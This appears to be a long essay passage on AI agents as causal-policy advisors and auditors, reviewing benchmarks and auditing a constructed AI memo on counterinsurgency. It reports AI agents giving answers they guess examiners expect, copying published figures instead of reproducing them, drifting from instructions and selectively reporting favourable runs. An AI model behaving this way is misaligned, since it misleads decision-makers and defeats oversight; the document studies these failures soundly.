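In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) tested whether AI agents abstain when they should. They generated each dataset from hidden equations and paired it with a story describing what causes what. Because they knew the full causal structure, they could work out whether the available variables were enough to identify the requested effect. If the variables were not enough, an agent passed only by abstaining. An agent failed if it abstained when the effect was identifiable, so it could not do well by always abstaining.

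The table shows results from the October 2026 version for seven of the twelve models, averaged over three runs. Percentages refer to the questions where abstention was correct or the agent abstained. The hard exam has more difficult causal structures and noisier data.

| | Realistic exam: correct | Realistic exam: answered wrongly instead of abstaining | Hard exam: correct | Hard exam: answered wrongly instead of abstaining | Hard exam: abstained wrongly |
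|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.8% | 4.2% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.5% | 21.8% | 72.7% | 10.5% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.4% | 39.6% | 56.8% | 30.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 38.8% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 3.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.1% | 47.9% | 84.1% | 14.7% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48.0% | 48.0% | 83.0% | 8.8% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 34.4% | 63.6% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 4.0% |

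GPT-6 Astra abstained almost exactly when it should have, a large improvement on GPT-5.5. However, the realistic exam had only about 16 questions where abstaining was correct, so each one changes the score on them by about six points. Safety refusals also affected Claude Fable 5.1's results on that exam. The hard exam excluded stories that had triggered such refusals in an initial screening.

Most of the unwarranted answers involved an instrument. In one story, farmers receive a subsidy that encourages irrigation, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Unmeasured soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy is a valid instrument but, like wind in the drone studies, it reveals the effect only where it changes the decision, in this case whether to irrigate. The question was about the average effect on all farms.

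Suppose irrigation adds 1 ton of erosion per hectare on the 30% of farms that respond to the subsidy, and 4 tons on the rest. Using the subsidy as an instrument gives an estimate of 1 ton, but the average effect across all farms is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 tons.

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered in all three runs that the data could not identify the average effect. Claude Opus 4.8 never gave that answer, and in one run it relied on a linearity assumption that the story did not support. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the instrument might give only the narrower effect, but it wrote that "the problem might not be that nuanced" and chose the wrong answer because it guessed that the examiner expected it. The analysts that adjusted their conclusions to suit a user behaved similarly, but Kimi had to guess what was wanted.

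Whether the mistake would mislead a minister depends on her decision. The effect on farms that respond to subsidies is close to what she needs if she is considering a slightly larger subsidy, but it could be badly wrong for a ban on irrigation. The most useful advisor would report the narrower effect and explain which farms it covers, but that answer would earn no credit on the benchmark.

Agents also abstained when they could have answered, especially where a policy works entirely through a measured intermediate step. Suppose a hidden threat affects both curfews and attacks, but curfews reduce attacks only by reducing night travel, and the threat does not affect travel directly. An analyst can then use the front-door method, which estimates how curfews change travel, estimates how travel changes attacks while controlling for curfews, and combines the two. On the 30 hard-exam tasks with this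 structure, the average pass rate was 40.8%, while GPT-6 Astra reached 86.7%.

The models were much worse at stating their uncertainty than at deciding when to abstain. Across both exams and all twelve models, intervals labelled 95% contained the true effect only 39% of the time. About three-quarters of the intervals that missed were centred close to the true effect but were too narrow. Leban and colleagues had deliberately blurred many of the measurements, so coverage may be better with cleaner data. But an advisor can choose a valid design, produce a good estimate and still greatly overstate how certain it is.

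The stories also described which variables affected which, including the unmeasured ones, and the models reconstructed that structure almost perfectly. A policy analyst usually lacks this information. GPT-6 Astra could abstain on the irrigation question because the story mentioned the soil. An agent with only records of drone strikes and attacks would have to think of unmeasured factors that might have influenced both. An auditor can test whether it does so by asking it, before it sees any data, what might have determined when and where the government acted, and then asking someone who knows the conflict to review the list.

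## AI systems as auditors of research

An AI system might notice that a published study never shows that its groups followed parallel trends before the policy, even if the system would not have thought of the right comparison itself. If it could catch such problems reliably, a ministry could use it to screen every study a memo relies on and send the doubtful ones to an expert.

### Eleven requirements

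*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a system that checks difference-in-differences studies. ARGUS rates whether a paper reports enough evidence for each of eleven requirements: parallel trends, no response to the policy before it begins, a sound method for policies that begin at different times, no spillovers onto the comparison group, a suitable comparison group, a sound statistical model, valid standard errors, a justified study period, no other policy at the same time, placebo or robustness tests, and consistent measurement. It does not assess whether the estimated effect is true.

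ARGUS handles each requirement separately. A search program scores every section and caption by how often it contains terms from a fixed list, such as "event study" for parallel trends, and keeps the top four. A language model then labels each passage as highly relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant. If all four are irrelevant, ARGUS returns "unknown" and moves to the next requirement. Otherwise the model uses the relevant and partly relevant passages to rate the risk as low (sufficient evidence), medium (partial evidence) or high (missing or flawed evidence). Auditing a paper costs about 25 cents.

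A low rating does not mean that the assumption is true. ARGUS could detect that Lyall's study of Chechnya has only one 90-day window before each strike, but it could not determine what the Russian gunners knew about the villages. It also does not calculate how large a departure from parallel trends would overturn a result.

### Planting flaws

Nobody knows the true effect in a real study, so nobody can grade an audit against it. Zhang and colleagues instead invented a short study of an environmental policy, with good evidence on all eleven requirements. They then weakened the evidence for one requirement at a time and audited the original and each weakened version.

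Suppose an invented study of a curfew shows that attacks in districts with and without the curfew moved together for two years beforehand. If a tester deletes that passage, a good auditor should start to flag the parallel trends assumption as unsupported. The tester can check this without knowing whether the curfew reduced attacks, increased them or did nothing, because she only needs to know what she deleted.

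Some of the planted flaws were omissions like this one. Others were passages rewritten to describe a faulty design, such as one in which outcomes began to change between the policy's announcement and its start. A flaw counted as detected if ARGUS rated the damaged requirement as medium or high risk. An auditor that flagged everything would detect every flaw, so the detection rate means little without the number of false alarms on the undamaged study.

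In the first version of the test, the detector got a perfect score because the planted sentences named the flaw in the same phrases it searched for, such as "non-zero pre-period coefficients". Zhang and colleagues rewrote the flaws in ordinary prose and added an automatic check that rejects any planted text containing the detector's phrases. The table shows the results after this change, with GPT-4o as the language model.

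| Method | Model calls per paper | Flaws detected, of 11 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0 | 2 (18%) | 5% to 48% |
| Model reads the whole study once for all requirements | 1 | 9 (82%) | 52% to 95% |
| Model reads the whole study for each requirement | 11 | 11 (100%) | 74% to 100% |
| ARGUS | up to 22 | 8 (73%) | 43% to 90% |

None of the methods raised a false alarm. ARGUS missed three flaws, all omissions, because the search found nothing once the evidence had been deleted, and ARGUS returned "unknown". A model that read the whole study could detect that the evidence was missing.

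With eleven flaws, even the gap between ARGUS and keyword matching is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Better evidence that the model's judgement helps comes from a test in which Zhang and colleagues gave the keyword program and the model identical passages. The program detected two flaws and the model ten (p = 0.008). On a larger set of 33 flaws, the three AI methods did not differ significantly, so the test can't establish which is best.

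All the flaws were edits to one invented study, so the finding of no false alarms is based on a single clean text. The same team wrote both the requirements and the flaws, and other people's mistakes might be harder to find. Results could also vary between runs. An earlier run of the same code had detected all eleven flaws, and the team could neither reproduce nor explain that score.

### Real papers and human labels

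Zhang and colleagues then ran ARGUS on 26 economics papers, including a well-known study of the minimum wage in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. ARGUS was intended for studies of climate policy, but none of these papers evaluated a climate policy in the narrow sense. ARGUS, which has to answer "unknown" when its search fails, did so in about 40% of assessments and answered "high risk" in about 44%. A simpler version, which read each paper once and was allowed to answer "unknown" sparingly, did so in only one of 275 assessments, so the permission evidently had little effect.

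Two people from outside the team independently rated five of the papers on all eleven requirements and then settled their differences, which gave 55 labels to compare with ARGUS's ratings. ARGUS abstained on 22 of them, but both annotators had found relevant evidence in 19 of those cases. An "unknown" therefore usually meant that ARGUS's search had missed evidence in the paper.

Of the 33 ratings ARGUS did give, 25 were harsher than the human labels, eight matched and none was more lenient. Most of the harsh ratings occur because the search finds a passage with the right vocabulary on the wrong subject. The model finds no evidence in that passage, and ARGUS reports that the paper has none. A ministry could discard a good study as a result.

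Lowering these ratings to medium raised the number of matches from 8 to 25. But the annotators had rated 46 of the 55 cases as medium, and a program that always answered "medium" would have matched 26 of the 33. The annotators were a student and a member of a vocational college, not a panel of specialists, so some of ARGUS's harsher ratings may have been right.

### Would a newer model fix it?

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes, and a system that read the whole paper for each requirement would not depend on a keyword search. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the whole-paper method with human labels on real papers.

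Replacing the model alone is not enough. With Claude Opus 4.8, ARGUS detected 30 of the 33 planted flaws but also raised 27 false alarms. Each of the eleven requirements had three planted flaws that shared one audit of the undamaged study, so a requirement flagged in that audit counted as three false alarms. ARGUS had therefore flagged nine of the eleven requirements in the undamaged study, and most of its detections would have occurred without any planted flaw.

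Errors are also harder to find in full-length papers than in short invented ones. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference manuscripts, such as an abstract that contradicted a table. Two older open-weight models found 12.1% of them in an ordinary review and 22.2% when instructed to cross-check claims. Newer models would probably find more, but an office should still list the checks it wants instead of asking for a general review.

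### Checks that need no judgement

An ordinary program does some checks better than a language model does. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a program that traces each number in a report back to the results file and the calculation log. It caught all 49 reports in which the report, file and log disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in all three. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually because it had worked out the result from the code.

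The AI auditor also objected to 12 of 74 reports that were supposed to be correct. Dong read the objections and found that eight described real defects in the test materials. A false-alarm rate measured in a test with planted flaws can therefore make an auditor look worse than it is, unless someone checks the objections counted as false alarms.

Simple rules also helped in Bertran and colleagues' experiment with thousands of AI analyses. In fewer than 1% of the analyses, the AI analyst mixed up the direction of the result, for example by declaring a hypothesis supported when the estimate had the opposite sign. The AI auditor did not consistently notice these errors, but a program that compared the estimated and predicted signs corrected them.

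### Re-running published code

An AI auditor can also test whether a study's data and code produce the published numbers. Alizadeh and colleagues built SocSci-Repro-Bench to measure how well AI agents do this. It has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, and a typical task asks for one coefficient from a table. The researchers ran each paper's code three times and kept only the results that matched the publication every time and ten that nobody could reproduce because data or code were missing. The scores therefore measure the agents' ability, not how much of social science is reproducible.

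Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 62.1% and 35.8% on the same two measures, partly because it often failed to get old code running. In 2024, the best agent scored 19% on the hardest part of a similar benchmark.

For an auditor, the ten irreproducible results matter most. The correct answer for these is that data or code are missing, but agents that could see the published paper tended to copy its number instead. In *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, an earlier version of the study, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues also tried a confirmatory prompt that included an instruction to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to those in the paper.

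| Correct answers on the ten irreproducible results | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code only | 100% | 100% |
| With the published paper | 63% | 90% |
| With the paper and the confirmatory prompt | 70% | 60% |

The earlier version reports that accuracy fell from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex. These declines have different baselines, because the 100% comes from runs without the paper and the 90% from runs with it. When both systems had the paper, adding the prompt lowered Codex's score by a further 30 points but raised Claude Code's by seven, so the paper alone accounts for Claude Code's decline. Each figure rests on ten tasks run three times each, so Claude Code's rise amounts to two answers out of thirty.

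On the other 211 tasks, a copied number would count as correct, so copying may partly explain why both agents scored higher overall when they had the paper. An office that wants to know whether a result reproduces should withhold the published figure until the agent has finished.

### Rebuilding an analysis from its description

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues had AI agents reproduce published results without seeing them. They used 48 economics and political science papers whose results the Institute for Replication had already reproduced. One AI model extracted a description of each paper's methods, without any results, and blanked out the numbers in the tables. A separate agent received the description, the empty tables and the data, and had to write new code to fill in the tables. A program then compared each number with the original. In preliminary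 versions, agents that could see the results often copied them.

The best system, GPT-5.4 with an open-source tool called OpenCode, gave no answer for 19% of the coefficients. Of the coefficients it did produce, 91% had the right sign. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. More than 80% of the coefficients it produced fell inside the original 95% confidence interval, and 43% were within 2% of the published value.

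The largest group of discrepancies came from papers that described their methods incompletely or inaccurately. One paper did not say which code in its dataset stood for the Democratic party. One agent guessed 100 and another guessed 200, which was correct. The second agent matched the published result more closely, but it had no better evidence for its guess.

An AI agent's single failed attempt to reproduce a study's results is weak evidence against the study. When Kohler and colleagues repeated such reproductions on 20 papers, about half of the coefficients differed significantly from one run to the next, though the overall grade for most tables barely changed. An auditor should rerun the agent and find the line of code responsible for a mismatch before reporting an error.

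Code that runs without errors may still produce wrong results. *CausalVerify* (2026), from the team behind ARGUS, tests AI-written causal analyses on simulated data, where the true effect is known. Of the analyses that ran, 15.5% failed verification. In a separate comparison, models recovered the correct result in 15.0% of eligible runs when they had to specify the design themselves, and in 51.5% when the researchers supplied the correct design and conventions.

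### Reproducible but not identified

A result may be called reproducible because rerunning the original code produces it again, because new code written from the paper's description produces it, or because it holds under reasonable changes to the analysis. A result can be reproducible in all three senses without being a causal effect.

In the invented country, repression misleadingly appears to add three attacks a month. The original code subtracts 3.6 from 6.6 and gets 3.0 every time. An agent that reads "we compared average attacks in months with and without repression" and writes its own code will also get 3.0. Switching to another standard model for counts does not change the result in any important way. All of these calculations use the same records, which do not show how many attacks there would have been without repression.

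The same thing happened with real data. Haddad and colleagues reproduced every table in the wind study of drone strikes, but a further test then undermined the study's instrument. Rerunning code can also reproduce a mistake. Auspurg and Brüderl obtained the published effect of researchers' ideology by rerunning code that contained an error. Rebuilding the analysis from its description is more likely to expose such an error, because the new code won't necessarily repeat it.

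Reproduction is still worth doing first, since debating the exclusion restriction has little point if the number came from a typing error. But reproducing a result doesn't explain why the government acted when it did, or reveal analyses that the researcher ran and set aside. Reviewers could pass most of the selectively reported immigration analyses because they couldn't see the ones set aside either.

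### Does the auditor share the advisor's errors?

The cheapest auditor is the AI model that wrote the memo, and its errors could easily be the same ones. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the value of a check as

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

Suppose an advisor makes 100 claims, of which 60 are right. An auditor accepts 54 of the right claims and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 66 accepted claims, 82% are right, up 22 percentage points from the original 60%. An auditor that tends to miss the same errors as the advisor might accept the same 54 right claims but 28 of the wrong ones. Then only 66% of the accepted claims are right, a gain of six points.

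Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of a different model family. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

Auditing an AI advisor with another company's model reduces the risk of shared mistakes but does not remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models' mistakes are more alike when the models share a developer or an architecture, but also when both are highly accurate. Leading models from rival companies may therefore make many of the same mistakes.

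Dong's experiment with scientific code is closer to auditing research. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs, and then both Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra checked them for faults. When the prompt specified which step to check, the OpenAI model flagged 73% of the faulty programs and Claude about 26%. But the OpenAI model also flagged twice as many correct programs (36% against 18%). Each result combined eight readings, and Claude's settings made its readings nearly identical, so repetition helped it less. The 47-point gap in detecting faulty programs therefore reflects differences in the models and settings as well as any tendency of Claude to miss its own mistakes.

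In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, a significant improvement. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models. Song also found that the Claude records lacked the model's raw output, which makes Claude's results harder to verify.

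*Gym-Anything* (2026) also reports an advantage for using a different model as the auditor, in a smaller comparison. A model auditing its own work on a software package found the main fault, and a different model found that fault and three more. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports no such advantage when AI panels looked for invalid shortcuts in solutions to science problems. The panel agreed with human experts 77.7% of the time when models could judge their own solutions and 75.4% when they could not.

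None of these experiments tested an auditor on causal policy claims that its own model had drawn from observational data. Evidence from related tasks favours using a capable model from another company, in a new session, without showing it the advisor's conclusion. This will not help with errors that come from sources the models share. The web pages that describe the altered infant health data as a randomised trial are available to every developer, so models from several companies could make GPT-5.3's mistake. An auditor that receives the same monthly records as the advisor also has no better information about what a government had learned from its informants.

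## A worked audit of an AI memo on repression

The memo below is a constructed example about an invented country, but the two studies it cites are real.

> *Constructed memo.* Research shows that firm repression cuts attacks by 24%. Lyall proved this in Chechnya, and Johnston and Sarbahi confirmed it in Pakistan. Our own analysis of 40 districts over two years supports this. Each additional security operation reduces attacks in the following month by 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.26), and the result is robust. The government should double operations in the seven northern districts, from five to ten a month in each, and should shell villages that shelter militants. We have high confidence that this will very likely reduce attacks there by a quarter within a year.

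The auditor has the data and the log in which the advisor's coding agent recorded its analyses. The security operations in the data are raids and curfews. The northern districts average four attacks a month each.

### Restating the claims

The auditor first restates each claim as an estimand.

| Claim in the memo | What the evidence measures |
|---|---|
| Repression "cuts attacks by 24%" | The change in insurgent attacks on a Chechen village over the 90 days after Russian shelling, relative to a similar village |
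| Pakistan "confirmed it" | Attacks in a tribal district in the week of a drone strike, relative to six other districts |
| Each operation "reduces attacks" by 0.20 | How much more attacks fell after months with more raids and curfews |
| The plan will cut attacks "by a quarter within a year" | No evidence in the memo measures this |

The minister would act on the claim in the last row. Manski (2025) points out in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that difference-in-differences identifies an average effect only for the places whose policy changed. Even a flawless version of Lyall's study would therefore estimate the effect of shelling on the villages that Russian gunners hit, not on the ones this government might shell.

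The tactic is different too. Most of the shelling in Lyall's study was harassment fire at random times, whereas the memo proposes to punish particular villages. *Random or Retributive?* (2016), an article on the Chechen wars, criticises earlier research for treating indiscriminate violence as random and overlooking retribution. It accepts that both kinds of violence reduced insurgent activity in the targeted places in the short term, but argues that neglect of timing and location has made it hard to judge whether they quell a rebellion.

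"Attacks" may also mean something different from what the minister expects. Only 5% of insurgent attacks in Chechnya directly targeted civilians, so we can infer little from Lyall's result about bombs in markets.

The memo's two percentages agree by coincidence, so neither supports the other. Lyall's 24% is about half an attack per village over three months, with a 95% interval from roughly 8% to 40%. The forecast of a quarter comes from the advisor's regression, which uses data that contain no shelling. In that regression, each operation prevents 0.20 attacks, so five more would prevent one of the four monthly attacks.

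### Matching the verbs to the designs

Lyall compared shelled villages with matched villages that were not shelled, so "reduced" is defensible for Chechnya if the timing and choice of targets were close to random, but "proved" is not. Johnston and Sarbahi could not have "confirmed" the result, because they studied a different weapon over a different period, and they urged caution about causal claims. Their findings support saying that the strikes they studied "were associated with" fewer attacks.

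The sentence about the advisor's own regression uses the word "reduces", but no research design supports that causal claim. The memo does not explain why the army carried out more operations in some months than in others. Until it does, the sentence should say only that attacks fell by 0.20 more for each additional operation in the month before.

### The assumption that carries the regression

According to the log, the agent fitted

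attacks next month − attacks this month = a + β × operations this month + error,

and estimated β at −0.20. This is the effect of an operation only if attacks would otherwise have changed by the same amount after busy months as after quiet ones. The memo gives no evidence for that assumption, which fails if the army acts after unusually violent months, as the Russian army may have done in Chechnya.

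Suppose a district normally has four attacks and five army operations a month. When attacks rise to five, the army carries out ten operations, and the next month attacks return to four. After an ordinary month, attacks stay at four. Five extra operations are therefore associated with a fall of one attack, or −0.20 per operation, even if the operations achieve nothing.

One extra attack in the months that prompted the army to act would therefore be enough to produce the whole estimate. If those months had only half an attack more than usual, half the estimated effect would remain. The auditor should report the one-attack threshold beside the estimate. It is more useful here than the robustness value (about 21%) because she already knows which confounder to suspect and has data on it.

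The confidence interval is also too narrow. The agent treated every month in every district as independent, although commanders plan operations for whole regions. If allowing for this doubled the standard error from 0.03 to 0.06, the interval would run from 0.08 to 0.32.

### What the memo left out

The log contains five analyses, and the memo reports the last.

| Run | Analysis | Attacks per operation | Standard error |
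|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacks next month, no adjustments | +0.15 | 0.04 |
| 2 | Attacks next month, adjusted for attacks this month | +0.01 | 0.03 |
| 3 | Change in attacks from this month to next | −0.09 | 0.03 |
| 4 | As run 3, without three border districts | −0.14 | 0.03 |
| 5 | As run 4, without two months after a ceasefire collapsed | −0.20 | 0.03 |

The memo describes an analysis of 40 districts, but run 5 used 37. The claim that the result is "robust" is false, and run 2 is the clearest evidence against it. A model that adjusts for this month's attacks gives the same estimate whether the outcome is next month's attacks or the change between months. Run 2 therefore shows that the estimated reduction in run 3 would disappear with that adjustment.

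Run 2 may also be wrong, because raids early in a month could prevent attacks later that month, and adjusting for the month's total would hide part of their effect. Adjusting for the previous month's attacks would avoid this problem, but the agent never tried it. An m-value would show how extreme −0.20 is among plausible analyses, but five runs by one agent are too few to estimate one.

Each exclusion may have seemed reasonable when the agent made it. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (Ashton, 2026) gives a similar composite example, in which an insurer's analyst uses an AI assistant to evaluate a rule meant to reduce unnecessary medical scans. The first estimate is a 3% reduction, which is not significant. The estimate rises to 5% with controls for age and sex (p = 0.08), 7% without emergency scans (p = 0.03) and 9% among continuously enrolled members (p = 0.01). The team reports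 the 9% estimate. Ashton calls this "invisible forking", because work with an AI assistant leaves no record of earlier attempts unless the analyst keeps one.

The memo's list of studies is just as selective. The most serious omission is Dell and Querubin's finding that bombing strengthened the insurgency in South Vietnam. Their study concerns bombardment, and its design accounts better than Lyall's for why some places were hit. The memo also omits the analyses of Israeli data that found a backlash, and every study that found more attacks after drone strikes.

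The memo also omits older work. An evidence summary by START, the terrorism research centre, cites a study in which violent acts by the British led to more violence by the Irish Republican Army. It cites another in which Israeli reprisals reduced terrorism only when they were unanticipated, and then only briefly. If operations doubled for a year, the increase would almost certainly stop being unanticipated.

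The phrase "research shows" also has no settled body of research behind it. Of the 192 studies that Radziszewski and Kharmats reviewed, 86 were case studies based only on secondary sources, and 19 used only descriptive statistics.

### Separating likelihood from confidence

The memo's last sentence gives both a confidence level and a degree of likelihood. *Analytic Standards* (2015), which is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), does not allow American intelligence analysts to combine the two in one sentence. It also gives each likelihood term a range of probabilities.

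| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence describes the basis for a judgement about how likely an event is. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. She might also give a curfew an even chance of working, but with low confidence, because one new document could change her mind.

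A note from the National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among the estimates that used terms for confidence without explaining them. That estimate and the attacks of September 11 prompted Congress to require reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty.

ODNI also asks analysts to state any assumption on which an argument depends, explain what follows if it is wrong, and identify evidence that would change the judgement. A version of the memo that follows these rules might read:

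> *Constructed revision.* Doubling raids and curfews in the northern districts has a roughly even chance of reducing attacks there over the next year. We have low confidence in this judgement because we do not know why the army acted when it did and because studies of other conflicts disagree. Attacks fell after months with many operations, but in the full data the fall disappears when we adjust for how violent those months were. We would give more weight to the fall if we had evidence that the army scheduled its operations in advance, without regard to recent violence. We do not recommend doubling operations on this evidence, and we recommend against shelling.

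"Roughly even" is a judgement, and another auditor could defend "unlikely" but not "very likely", which would mean a probability of at least 80%. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

### The same audit of the opposite claim

A different advisor could use the same log to argue the reverse.

> *This is a constructed mirror memo.* Research shows that repression always backfires. Dell and Querubin proved it in Vietnam, Mahmood and Jetter proved it in Pakistan, and a START (2015) review confirms it. In our 40 districts, each security operation causes 0.15 more attacks the following month (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). The government should end all operations. Attacks will almost certainly fall.

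The estimands do not match the recommendation here either, because none of the evidence concerns ending raids and curfews altogether. Dell and Querubin studied bombing, and their estimate for attacks was not statistically significant. "Always" would require every case to agree, and Lyall's result alone casts doubt on that. The START review reports only that most studies of coercive methods found they "tend to" produce a backlash, especially when governments used them exclusively and indiscriminately.

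The memo's regression is run 1, which doesn't account for the army sending more troops where it expects trouble. Adjusting for the current month's attacks reduces the estimate from +0.15 to +0.01. The memo omits that adjusted run, along with Lyall, Johnston and Sarbahi, and the replication that undermined Mahmood and Jetter's wind instrument. "Almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%, and nothing in the memo supports that. The revision should say that the data do not show whether fewer operations would raise or lower attacks, and state low confidence for the same reasons as before.

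A minister who received both memos would face "duelling certitudes", a term Manski (2011) uses in *Policy analysis with incredible certitude*. Choosing the narrower interval would not resolve the conflict, because neither interval accounts for the reason the memos disagree.

### What the office should have fixed first

Most of these faults would have been easier to prevent than to find. Ashton proposes an Analysis Contract with three conditions that an analyst must meet before asking an AI system to estimate a causal effect.

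Under the first condition, the analyst writes down what the method requires of the data and decides what happens if a requirement is not met. A "stop" means that she must find other data, change the method or present the result as descriptive. A "flag" means that she must carry out a sensitivity analysis, and a "branch" leads to further requirements for that design. For the memo, the list might include these:

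| Requirement | Type | If the data do not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A record of why the army chose its months and districts | Stop | Report an association only |
| The same recording of attacks in border districts as elsewhere | Flag | Give results with and without those districts |
| Operations increasing everywhere at once | Branch | Use a method suited to policies that start at different times |

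The second condition is a data audit. The analyst finds out who produced the dataset and how they changed it, checks whether the definition of the outcome stayed the same, and plots the outcome over time for the groups she intends to compare. Ashton considers this plot the most important check. In one of her composite examples, a state adopts a reading programme in the same year that it changes its reading test, so a change in scores caused by the new test looks like an effect of the programme. In the country the memo covers, soldiers might file the attack reports. If so, more patrols could produce more reports even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

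The third condition is that the analyst states what would count against the claim. She names one main specification, the results that would make her distrust it, and what she will disclose whatever happens. She also says whether her team has a stake in the answer. Here she could have written, "If adjusting for earlier violence removes the reduction, we will not report one." The office would then have learned of the problem from Run 2, before anyone drafted a recommendation.

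An analyst who asks the AI system whether the data meet the conditions should have somebody else check the answers. Ashton warns that the analyst may get a confident yes because her question suggests that she wants one.

### A search with a log and held-out data

An office may still want an agent to try many models. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, shows how to do this more openly. The researcher writes instructions, locks the program that scores each attempt, lets the agent edit only one script, and keeps a log of every attempt and its score. After the search ends, the researcher tests the winning script once on data the agent could not access.

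Shin tried this on a forecasting problem in which Claude Code had to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro area economic growth. The table shows Claude Code's typical error divided by the error of a simple average of the forecasts, so a figure below 1 means Claude Code was more accurate.

| | Attempts | Search data, to 2016 | Held-out data, 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | 232 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
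| Search 2 | 228 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Search 3 | 201 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

All three searches beat the simple average on the data they used. On new data, the third did worse than the average, while the other two kept part of their advantage. With only 36 new quarters, neither of these two improvements was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.13).

The log also shows that the agent drifted from its task. Shin wanted a way to tune one method and told the agent not to combine it with others, but in the same instructions told it to combine earlier near-misses or try something more radical if it ran out of ideas. The second search ended with a quite different method that ranked the forecasters and corrected for recent errors. It is harder for a program to check whether an agent respected the purpose of an instruction than whether it edited only the permitted file.

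Such a log would have shown all five runs, but held-out data would not have exposed the memo's main error. If the army keeps doubling its operations after months with five attacks, attacks will keep returning to four, and new data will again give −0.20. Held-out data can show that a pattern in the original data was due to chance, but not what causes a pattern that persists, and Shin says that they do not validate a causal interpretation.

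The choice of score matters for the same reason. Shin describes a study of schooling and wages in which the agent searches for the controls that best predict wages, while the researcher handles the inference about schooling separately. If the agent were instead scored on the p-value for schooling, the procedure would automate p-hacking.

### Backdated plans, incomplete logs and urgent decisions

An analyst can look at the results first and write the plan afterwards. Ashton accepts that plans are fragile where an organisation rewards favourable findings. She recommends a check by someone who does not report to the sponsor of the analysis. A ministry could also withhold the data until that person has received the plan.

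This does not fully work for old data, because the analyst may already know them. Shin notes that an AI model could also have been trained on information about the held-out period, even if the files were never in its workspace. Data that do not exist yet give better protection. If the office files its plan today and tests it on the next six months of attacks, nobody can have fitted the plan to the results.

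An agent can depart from even a genuine plan. In the experiment on immigration, Claude Code ran far more models than it had planned. The auditor therefore has to compare the plan with the log, which may have gaps. In Shin's searches, the agent itself recorded each score and described each attempt in one line. It discarded 504 of its 661 attempts. The published archive contains the logs and the final code but not the full version history, so an outsider can read about the discarded attempts but cannot rerun them.

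An office can close some of these gaps by running the scoring program on a computer without internet access and having the program write the log and save a copy of every script. Even a complete log would miss analyses that someone ran elsewhere, so the office still couldn't be sure that the logged search was the only one.

Urgency is the hardest objection to answer. After a bombing, a minister may have to decide within hours. ODNI's directive requires analysis to arrive in time for readers to act on it, but it also lets analysts adapt the standards to the time available. In an emergency, the office could write down the estimand, the main specification and one result that would count against the claim, and leave the full data audit for later. If it cannot do even that, it can describe what happened after past operations without claiming that the operations caused it.

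A short deadline does not strengthen a weak causal claim, but it is a reason to prefer measures that the government can reverse and that expire unless renewed. There is no direct evidence on how well this works in a ministry. Ashton has not tested the contract in the field, and Shin's experiment concerned growth forecasts.

### Deciding with a range of effects

A minister can make a reasonable decision without knowing the effect. Manski has argued for decades that analysts should report the range of effects that the data and credible assumptions allow, instead of adding assumptions until one number remains. Stronger assumptions give sharper but less credible conclusions, a trade-off he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

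Sometimes every value in the estimated range supports the same decision. Lyall estimates that shelling in Chechnya saved between 25 and 120 soldiers and allied militiamen (the 95% interval), while the shells killed at least 265 people. Even at the top of the interval, and even if his design is sound, shelling killed more than twice as many people as it saved over the 90-day periods he studied. A minister who counts all those lives equally can reject shelling without settling whether it deters violence or provokes it.

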